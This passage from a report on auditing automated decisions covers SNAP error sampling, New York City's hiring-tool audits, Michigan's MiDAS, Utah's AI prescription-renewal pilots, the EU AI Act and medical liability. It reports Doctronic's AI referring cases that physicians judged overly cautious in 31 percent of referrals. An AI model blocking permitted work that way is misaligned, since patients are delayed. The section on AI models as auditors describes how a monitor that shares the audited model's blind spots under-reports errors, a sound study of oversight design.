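Shrinking the typical interval from 4.4 points to 2 would take about five times as many cases. At the current cost per review, that would cost about $500 million a year, a twentieth of the money the errors involve. A cheaper option is to account for the uncertainty in the penalty rule. An older SNAP penalty, still in force, applies only if the lower end of a state's interval is more than 5 percent above the national rate for two years running, so uncertainty favors the state. A regulator of the insurer's model might instead require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit, because patients would otherwise bear the risk of a small sample.

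The payment error rate also leaves out families whom a state wrongly refuses. States draw a separate sample of denied and terminated cases, but according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, reviewers record an error if the notice to the household was unclear, even when the denial was correct. In USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* figures for 2024, the resulting error rate was 82.3 percent in Georgia and 18.4 percent in Idaho. Many of Georgia's errors may have been unclear notices, so its rate doesn't show how many households it wrongly refused.

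Only the payment error rate determines how much a state pays, so a state can reduce its bill by turning away applicants whose circumstances are complicated. An insurer would create the same incentive if it rewarded managers for a low rate of wrong approvals and didn't measure wrong denials.

Penalties also tempt states to interfere with the measurement. The USDA's inspector general once found that states were using consultants and error review committees to argue away individual errors instead of making better decisions. The federal second review is important because the first reviewers work for the state that would pay the penalty. More recently, the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* cited reporting from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs that the two-year exemption may tempt officials to keep error rates high. Under the exemption,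 a state with a 14 percent error rate pays nothing at first, while a state at 12 percent pays 15 percent of its benefits.

The penalties have also prompted real repairs. Cato reports that Indiana paid for 65 positions on a team that checks extra cases before benefits go out, and that its preliminary 2026 rate was 6.06 percent, down from 9.77. Thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C., have reported lower preliminary rates than in 2025. The final federal figures are still to come, and with intervals this wide some states would improve by chance, but chance alone would not usually lower the rates of so many. According to Legis1, a Senate draft of the farm bill would delay the charge by a year, but the version the House passed would not.

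### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit of each tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rate is 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives women an impact ratio of 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

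Employers can calculate this ratio without knowing which applicants deserved to advance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) suggests that the city chose it for this reason. But without that knowledge, the audit can't measure errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. A tool that advanced the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women would score a perfect 1.0 while getting every woman's application wrong. A low ratio is still a reason to investigate a tool.

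For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5 percent. A tool could place half of all men and half of all women above the median and still fill the top 5 percent with men.

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found serious problems with the data. Sixteen percent of the audit reports used invented test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one used randomly generated scores. Employers could also pool their data, so an employer might publish an audit that contained few or none of its own applicants. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whose groups are small enough to need separate samples.

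In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. If 50 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40 in 150, if none of the 50 were selected, or as high as 90 in 150, if all were. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

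Even as published, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a low ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance says so, although a state law signed in December 2025 makes it clearer that applicants can sue over practices with a discriminatory effect. An employer that publishes a low ratio may therefore be giving evidence to someone who later sues, which is a reason to avoid the audit.

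Many employers may be doing that, but outsiders can't tell. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. The last is easy to argue because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit.

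The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

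The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. A shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test complaints were misrouted and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that an audit was missing or badly done.

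Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, that borrows from New York's law but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's testing for bias in a discrimination case, so employers have a reason to test seriously. A bias audit would be more useful if it included a sample of rejected applications that people judged without seeing the tool's score, as the insurer's panel does with its files.

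### AI models as auditors

An AI model could read all 10,000 of the insurer's files every day, which would remove sampling uncertainty but not the auditor's own mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, and the auditor catches 80 percent of these errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct decisions. It would flag 258 files a day, 160 of them real errors, and report an error rate of 2.6 percent. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the decision model and caught only 20 percent of the errors, it would report 1.4 percent. Reading more files would not correct either estimate.

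The insurer could borrow the food assistance scheme's method, which uses a smaller, more expensive review to correct a larger, cheaper one. The AI would judge every file, and the specialist panel would judge a random sample of the same files without seeing the AI's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would show how often the AI misses errors and how often it raises false alarms, and regression could then correct the AI's estimate of the overall error rate. With the better AI auditor, the panel would need to review about 1,550 files instead of 3,000 to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. With the worse one it would need about 2,850, saving almost nothing. Either way, the estimate would be unbiased as long as the insurer kept the human sample.

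An AI auditor is also useful for finding errors. Seven doctors could read the 258 files that the better auditor flags each day, 160 of which would contain mistakes, compared with about five in a random batch of the same size. Random sampling would still have to continue, because the flagged files don't include the 40 errors the auditor misses.

There is little evidence on how accurate such auditors are. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI systems in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic working conditions. The most relevant encouraging results come from the tests, described earlier, of Anthropic's classifier for dangerous commands and of the traffic lights that warned physicians about doubtful advice. Neither test involved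 reopening past decisions about people, where the auditor has to notice, for example, that page 40 contradicts the letter.

Simpler automatic checks can run alongside the audit. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy can fall while the computers it runs on appear to be working normally. A program can compare each day's requests with past ones and raise an alarm if, for example, the share of scanned files doubles. This check, like the distance safeguard in the river study, gives no warning when the right answers change but the requests stay the same. An AI auditor would catch a change in the insurer's policy only if someone had given it the new text.

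The insurer should choose an auditor model from a different developer than the decision model and have it work from the original records, so that the two make fewer of the same mistakes. The insurer can test the auditor on errors the panel has already confirmed, as it does with its doctors. When either model changes, the panel has to judge a new sample, because an auditor that caught 80 percent of the old model's mistakes may miss most of the new model's.

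## When an audit can stand in for individual review

If auditors can find and fix a fault and reopen the cases it affected, the insurer may not need doctors to read files before decisions take effect. Its quarterly audit takes 84 reviewer-days, while careful review of every request takes 278 doctors every day. The argument for replacing those doctors with the audit has five premises.

1. Auditors can recognise an error after the decision.
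2. The insurer can undo the harm or compensate the patient.
3. Errors recur, so correcting the system after one error prevents others.
4. Little time passes between a decision and its audit.
5. Auditors can halt the system and reopen past cases.

The third premise has the largest effect on the number of errors. Careful review cuts the insurer's daily errors from 200 to 138, which prevents about 22,300 errors over a year of four 90-day quarters. Suppose the insurer instead relies on audits alone, and in the first audit its auditors trace 40 percent of the errors to software that skips pages, as in the earlier example. Repairing the software prevents 7,200 errors in each of the other three quarters, or 21,600 in total, and the insurer can also reopen the 7,200 affected cases from the first quarter. The year's audits take 336 reviewer-days, compared with about 100,000 for full review. But if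 every error had a different cause, the auditors would correct about 60 errors a quarter and prevent no later ones.

This comparison counts a denial that the insurer reverses two months later as a success. That is fair for a $350 blood test but much less so for an operation, so the argument can fail on its second premise even when the numbers support it.

### Four decisions

The table applies the premises to a card payment blocked by a bank, a benefits cut, a drug prescription and a prison sentence.

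| Premise | Card-fraud block | Benefit cut | Drug prescription | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors recognisable** | Yes, when the cardholder confirms the payment | Usually, from pay records and an interview | Sometimes, but a bad outcome may have another cause | Rarely, because people disagree about the right sentence |
| **Harm reversible** | Mostly | The money is, an eviction may not be | Depends on the drug | No |
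| **Errors recur** | Yes | Yes | Often, for the same drug or type of patient | Partly |
| **Short interval** | Minutes | Weeks, if the agency samples early | Days or months | Often years |
| **Power to halt and reopen** | The bank has both | The agency usually has both | A physician can stop the remaining pills | Only a court can reopen the case |

Card-fraud blocks are a clear case where an audit can stand in for individual review. If the bank's software stops a genuine purchase, the cardholder can confirm it by text message and try again. The block may still cause trouble for a traveller with no other card. But requiring an employee to approve each suspicious payment first would also make honest customers wait, causing much the same harm as the errors.

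The prison sentence meets few of these conditions. Auditors can sometimes spot a plain mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. But they can't check whether four years was the right sentence the way a cardholder can confirm a payment, and money can't give a prisoner the years back. Courts still have good reason to audit sentences in addition to having a judge decide each case, because a pattern of harsher sentences for one group may show up only across hundreds of cases.

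Benefit cuts and prescriptions fall between these two, and governments have tried automating both.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and it could treat silence as fraud. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

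The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. In the cases it reviewed where staff had played some part, about 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of claim, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Even with staff involved, the findings were wrong too often to be a good reason for taking someone's wages.

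Three of the premises held in Michigan: reviewers could recognise the errors, the errors came from a few faulty rules, and the agency had the power to stop the software and reverse its findings. But the review came years after the first accusations. The agency refunded money, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit, but some of the people the agency had accused had already filed for bankruptcy.

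An early audit would have needed very few files. If the software made its findings at an even pace, it made about 1,000 a month. In a random sample of ten from the first month, there was a 97 percent chance that at least eight would be wrong. Stopping the software then would have spared more than 21,000 people. The first 1,000 would still have been falsely accused, but the agency could have kept them from losing money by waiting a month before it collected anything. The state had already paid the disputed benefits, so the delay would have cost it little. Any organisation that can postpone the harmful step until auditors have checked a sample can make the second premise true for a decision that would not otherwise satisfy it.

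### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

MiDAS ran without auditors, but the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had a team of them for nearly 15 years. They made no measurable difference to the decisions they read. About 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, more than 500 each. The auditors were staff attorneys who reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

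*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) treated the programme as an experiment, because chance determined which drafts the attorneys read. It compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases, most of them from 2003 to 2016. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back. The programme had no appreciable effect on either outcome.

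That result is evidence more about a second reading of individual cases before release than about audits. The comparison can't show whether judges learned from the memoranda, because a judge who did would write better decisions in both reviewed and unreviewed cases.

The findings on how the Board measured its accuracy are more relevant to audits. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account by the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that for over a decade the Board told Congress that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when the attorneys had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time. Appealed decisions are probably worse than average, and the court may return a case because the judge explained it badly, even if the outcome was right. But Ho and colleagues also found that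 the attorneys were extremely deferential when counting errors. The accuracy rate was one of the Board's performance measures, which affected its funding, so strict attorneys would have made their own employer look bad. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and came to regard its accuracy rate as "an essentially arbitrary number".

GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the Board again in 2023. The Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month and monitoring court rulings on veterans' appeals, but it had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. Unless the Board knows those causes, the third premise gives no support, because reviewers can correct a draft but don't know what to fix to prevent the same errors.

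At the insurer, the specialist panel should therefore answer to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the error rate. The insurer could also compare the panel's verdicts with those of outside reviewers who hear appeals. If those reviewers regularly overturned denials the panel had judged correct, the panel's definition of an error would be too narrow.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing in stages whether audits can replace individual review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time. The first medical agreement, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps. Patients prove their identity and photograph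 an old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The original agreement listed 192 drugs and moved from individual review to audit in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians would review every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every renewal after it had gone to the pharmacy. After that, they would read 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Utah has since approved similar pilots. In one, an app made by Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing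 Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Sample after that | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctronic, renewals (original terms)** | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month | State approval, based on agreed benchmarks |
| **Legion Health, renewals** | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
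| **Nolla Health, acne treatment** | First 100 patients | Next 400, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed case that required a physician |

Utah has tightened Doctronic's terms since then. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly of common blood-pressure pills, could have allowed every other drug on the list to advance. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients.

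Most of the evidence so far comes from the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 91 percent is the better guide, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the figure but not lower it.

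The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31 percent of these referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the threshold, and the agreement rate measured at the old threshold would not apply to the new one.

Doctronic's 91 percent would not meet the standard for either of the other two pilots. But according to slides that the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presented to the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians typically agree with one another on about 91 percent of renewals, a system could reach 98 percent mainly because it handles easier cases or because its reviewers tend to accept its answer. The standard would be more useful if physicians also judged some requests without seeing the AI's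 recommendation.

Even a high agreement rate is weak evidence that rare harm is absent. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient. A batch of 250 would contain no such renewal 78 percent of the time, and a batch of 1,250 would contain none 29 percent of the time. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are reassuring about common errors, but they don't rule out an error that happens once in 1,000 renewals.

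The interval before review matters because a renewal supplies pills for weeks. A physician who reviewed each case within a week could reach a patient with a wrong 90-day supply after about seven days of pills. A monthly check might reach the patient after 30 days, and a 10 percent sample would miss nine such patients in ten. According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic samples 10 percent of cases as early as the second phase, whereas the original agreement requires physicians to read all of them. On these figures, the agreement's version is much safer.

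In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This is a problem for the first premise, because an auditor who read the AI's questions and the patient's answers could find that the AI had followed every refill guideline, even though a physician who examined the patient would have changed the drug. The agreement partly addresses this risk by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

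The state kept the pilot running. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Delay also does harm. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of medication non-adherence to difficulty getting prescriptions. The state said on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

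Audits have not yet replaced physician review of Doctronic's recommendations. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve each one. The agreement's first term ran until October, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

The office says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. By that rule, acne creams are good candidates for testing, since their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The original Doctronic list also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Taking them when they are no longer safe can cause serious bleeding, and going without them can lead to a stroke. Reviewing every renewal of these two drugs before it goes out would make sense even after the rest of the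 list had moved to sampling.

### A judgement of one's own case

Some people would reject the substitution argument even if all five premises were true. If the insurer wrongly refuses a patient an operation, she gains nothing from learning that its decisions are right 98 percent of the time, or that her case helped the auditors protect someone else. She can say that the insurer owed her a decision about her own circumstances, made by someone who could listen to her reasons.

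If a patient is owed an accurate decision, a well-audited model may serve her better than a tired doctor. But accuracy isn't enough if she is owed a hearing, and neither is a 43-second review by a doctor. Defenders of automation reply that the insurer can offer a hearing afterwards to anyone who wants one. They argue that most patients are content with their decisions, so doctors' time is better spent on those who object.

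Figures from Medicare Advantage count against that reply. According to the health research organisation KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore changed about 306,000 denials, while about 2.8 million were never appealed.

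Nobody knows how many of those 2.8 million unappealed denials were wrong. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, and some won because their doctor sent in a missing record, which doesn't mean the original decision was careless. But if only one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, that would be 280,000 patients, nearly as many as won their appeals. These figures cover denials made with or without AI, so they measure how well appeals work as a safeguard and don't measure AI's accuracy.

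Suppose patients appealed the insurer's denials at the same rate. Of its 1,000 daily denials, 150 are wrong, and patients would appeal 117. If wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, they would file about 18 of those appeals, and about 132 wrong denials would stand each day even if the doctors hearing the appeals never made a mistake. If every appeal came from a wrongly denied patient, 33 would still stand. Colorado's right to human review after an adverse decision has the same limit, because the patient has to request the review.

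Appeals can also take too long. SIEPR reports that a veteran's disputed claim took an average of seven years to resolve, and that in one quarter of 2016 the Veterans Benefits Administration counted 7 percent of cases as resolved because the veteran had died. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, since a family might have nothing to live on while it waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits before the full hearing, after weighing what the person stood to lose, how much an earlier hearing would reduce mistakes, and what that hearing would cost the government.

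Appeals also miss wrong approvals. If an AI system in Utah renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking, she has received what she asked for, so only a physician or an auditor could find the mistake.

An appeal is a better substitute for individual review if the organisation makes appealing easy and delays any harm until the appeal is decided. The insurer could let patients object by replying to a text message and have a doctor phone anyone it refuses an operation. A benefits office could keep paying until the hearing. When an appeal succeeds, the insurer should also search for other denials with the same cause, so that patients who never objected benefit too. Reviewing every denial beforehand would still protect patients better where the treatment is urgent, and it would take only 28 doctors.

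### Oversight and monitoring in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires both human oversight and later monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and criminal justice. Its credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, which fits the result for the blocked card. For health insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing, so it is less clear whether it would cover a private insurer's model for approving treatment.

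The Act requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A deployer could therefore comply with the oversight rules while its system decided most cases alone, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still limit solely automated decisions.

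Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system in use. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. The developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, correct faults, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Because the developer hears from many deployers, it could notice a fault that causes only one wrong decision a day at each.

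These duties support the third and fifth premises, but they leave gaps. The Act doesn't say how many past decisions a deployer should sample, and an organisation could monitor its computers closely without checking whether any decision was right. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions but sets no general duty to reopen old cases after a repair. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. MiDAS ran for almost two years, so a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period could discover a similar fault after deleting records it needed to trace everyone harmed.

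The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus package postpones them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

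## Liability when a person signs the decision

If a doctor signs a decision that turns out to be wrong, the patient has an identifiable person to blame. The patient may also be able to sue the doctor's employer or the company that made the model. A court then has to decide whose carelessness caused the harm and how to divide the cost.

### Negligence and the employer

The usual basis for such a claim is negligence, which requires duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a hospital's software reads a brain scan and recommends sending the patient home. The scan shows a bleed, but the doctor agrees without opening it, and the patient is left disabled. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care because she was treating him. She breached it if a reasonably competent doctor would have opened the scan. The damage is the patient's disability, and the doctor's breach caused it if opening the scan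 would probably have led to treatment that prevented it. The software's mistake does not excuse her if checking the scan was part of her job.

The insurer's reviewing doctors don't treat the patient, and American courts have disagreed about whether they owe patients a duty. People insured through a private employer face another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004) that federal law prevented them from suing under state law over a refusal of coverage. They can claim the benefit itself, but generally not compensation for harm they suffered without it.

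Where a patient can sue, a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps decide whether the doctor breached their duty of care. Under this test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. On the earlier figures for the insurer's denials, a careful reading prevents an average of $960 of harm per file (0.15 × 0.8 × $8,000) and costs about $45 in the doctor's time and wrong overrides, so signing those denials unread is clearly careless. However, courts rarely do this calculation and usually judge doctors by what competent colleagues would have done.

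A patient can lose even when the breach is obvious, because they must also prove causation by showing that careful review would probably have changed the result. Suppose hurried doctors catch 20 of every 100 errors and careful ones catch 80, including the same 20. Careful doctors would have caught 60 of the 80 errors that hurried ones miss, or 75 percent, so a patient harmed by one of those 80 can probably prove causation. If careful doctors caught only 50 of the 100, they would have caught 30 of those 80, or 37.5 percent, and the patient would lose. Claims against careless reviewers are therefore harder to win when even careful people are bad at spotting a model's mistakes. Some courts apply the doctrine of loss of chance, which would let the patient in the second case recover 37.5 percent of the damages.

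Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing careless itself. In practice, the hospital or its insurer usually pays. Vicarious liability generally does not cover independent contractors, and many doctors in American hospitals are contractors. The employer can also be negligent in its own right, for example by giving its doctors 43 seconds per file. This matters when the reviewer did everything a reasonable doctor could have done in the circumstances, because the employer is then not vicariously liable.

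### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen examined what happens when a physician accepts or rejects an AI recommendation. The recommendation can be for standard care, meaning what competent physicians would normally do, or for something unusual, and it can be right or wrong. This makes eight combinations. In four of them the patient comes to no harm, so there is nothing to sue over. The table shows the other four.

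| The AI recommends | The advice is | The physician | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Not liable |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Liable |

The physician is liable in the two cases where they departed from standard care, whatever the AI recommended. A physician who rejects correct but nonstandard advice is not liable, even though the patient would have done better with it. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the safest way to use medical AI, to avoid liability, was to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. That would waste much of its value, because AI used only to confirm decisions can't improve them. They expected the standard of care to shift if the profession came to rely on AI, and a physician who ignored a good system might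 then be departing from that standard.

A doctor at the insurer who signs a wrong denial is probably not negligent if they read the file as a competent colleague would have, but probably is if they signed without reading it and the law recognises a duty to the patient. A doctor who rejects the model's correct recommendation to approve has denied care that the policy covers, and the record will show that the model was right.

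### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and they don't necessarily reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant judged a physician after reading one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

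When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice were less likely to be blamed than those who rejected it, as Price, Gerke and Cohen would predict. But when the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care got no similar protection. Participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a reasonable physician would do. The researchers concluded that the threat of lawsuits was less likely to discourage physicians from using AI than many people feared.

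*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that no AI was involved. Others read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, or that the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Two further groups also learned how often the AI made the relevant kind of mistake. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

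| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, with its rate of missed cases | 34% | 56% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| AI flagged it, with its rate of false alarms | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct alarm, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave the radiologist little protection. The share of participants siding with the patient fell from 56 to 50 percent, which could easily be chance with groups of about 130 people. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept every alarm, including the false ones, and to order scans and biopsies that patients don't need.

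Telling participants about false alarms cut the figure from 73 to 49 percent for the brain bleed, but by only six points for the cancer, which could be due to chance. The brain bleed result makes sense, because a radiologist who has dismissed many false alarms from the same software has good reason to doubt the next one. A hospital or insurer that audits its model will have its false-alarm figures ready when a patient sues.

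Both experiments used short written stories. A real jury hears experts explain the standard of care, receives instructions from a judge and may argue for hours, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The differences between versions of a story are therefore better evidence than the percentages, which are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

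Patients who can't sue for negligence may still be able to sue for breach of contract. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who needed care after a hospital stay filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in federal court in Minnesota. The case depends on what the company promised about who would make its decisions. The dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

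Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against insurers' practices, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm classified his rehabilitation as complete. His family then paid for almost a year of care, until he died. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

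If that target applied to each patient, a projected stay of 20 days would leave staff less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, they could keep one patient longer only by discharging another early. Either rule would give reviewers a strong reason not to disagree with the program, even though they had formal authority to do so.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. It describes about 2,000 care coordinators who can approve care but can't deny it. Judging by its examples, they are mostly nurses and therapists. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The directors review each patient's records individually, apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators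 use the program to plan the patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing the case, though they make the final choice of date.

Even on this account, the program can affect when a patient's coverage comes up for review, and a patient whose case nobody reviews on a given day keeps the bed. Once a case comes up, a physician who judged it independently could still keep the patient there. The company's position has also become more detailed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) recorded UnitedHealth as denying that it used nH Predict at all, although the judge may have been summarizing a narrower denial.

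In that February 2025 opinion, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims, including one for a form of negligence, because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans. He let the patients proceed with the other two. One alleges that UnitedHealth broke its contract with them, and the other that it broke the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten duty not to deprive the other side of what the contract promised. The plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions about their care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether any particular patient needed more care.

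Like the ruling against Cigna over its PxDx system, this one enforces a promise that the company chose to make, so an insurer could reduce its exposure by rewording its documents. The federal rule that a health professional must review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage would still apply, but these two claims enforce only the plan documents.

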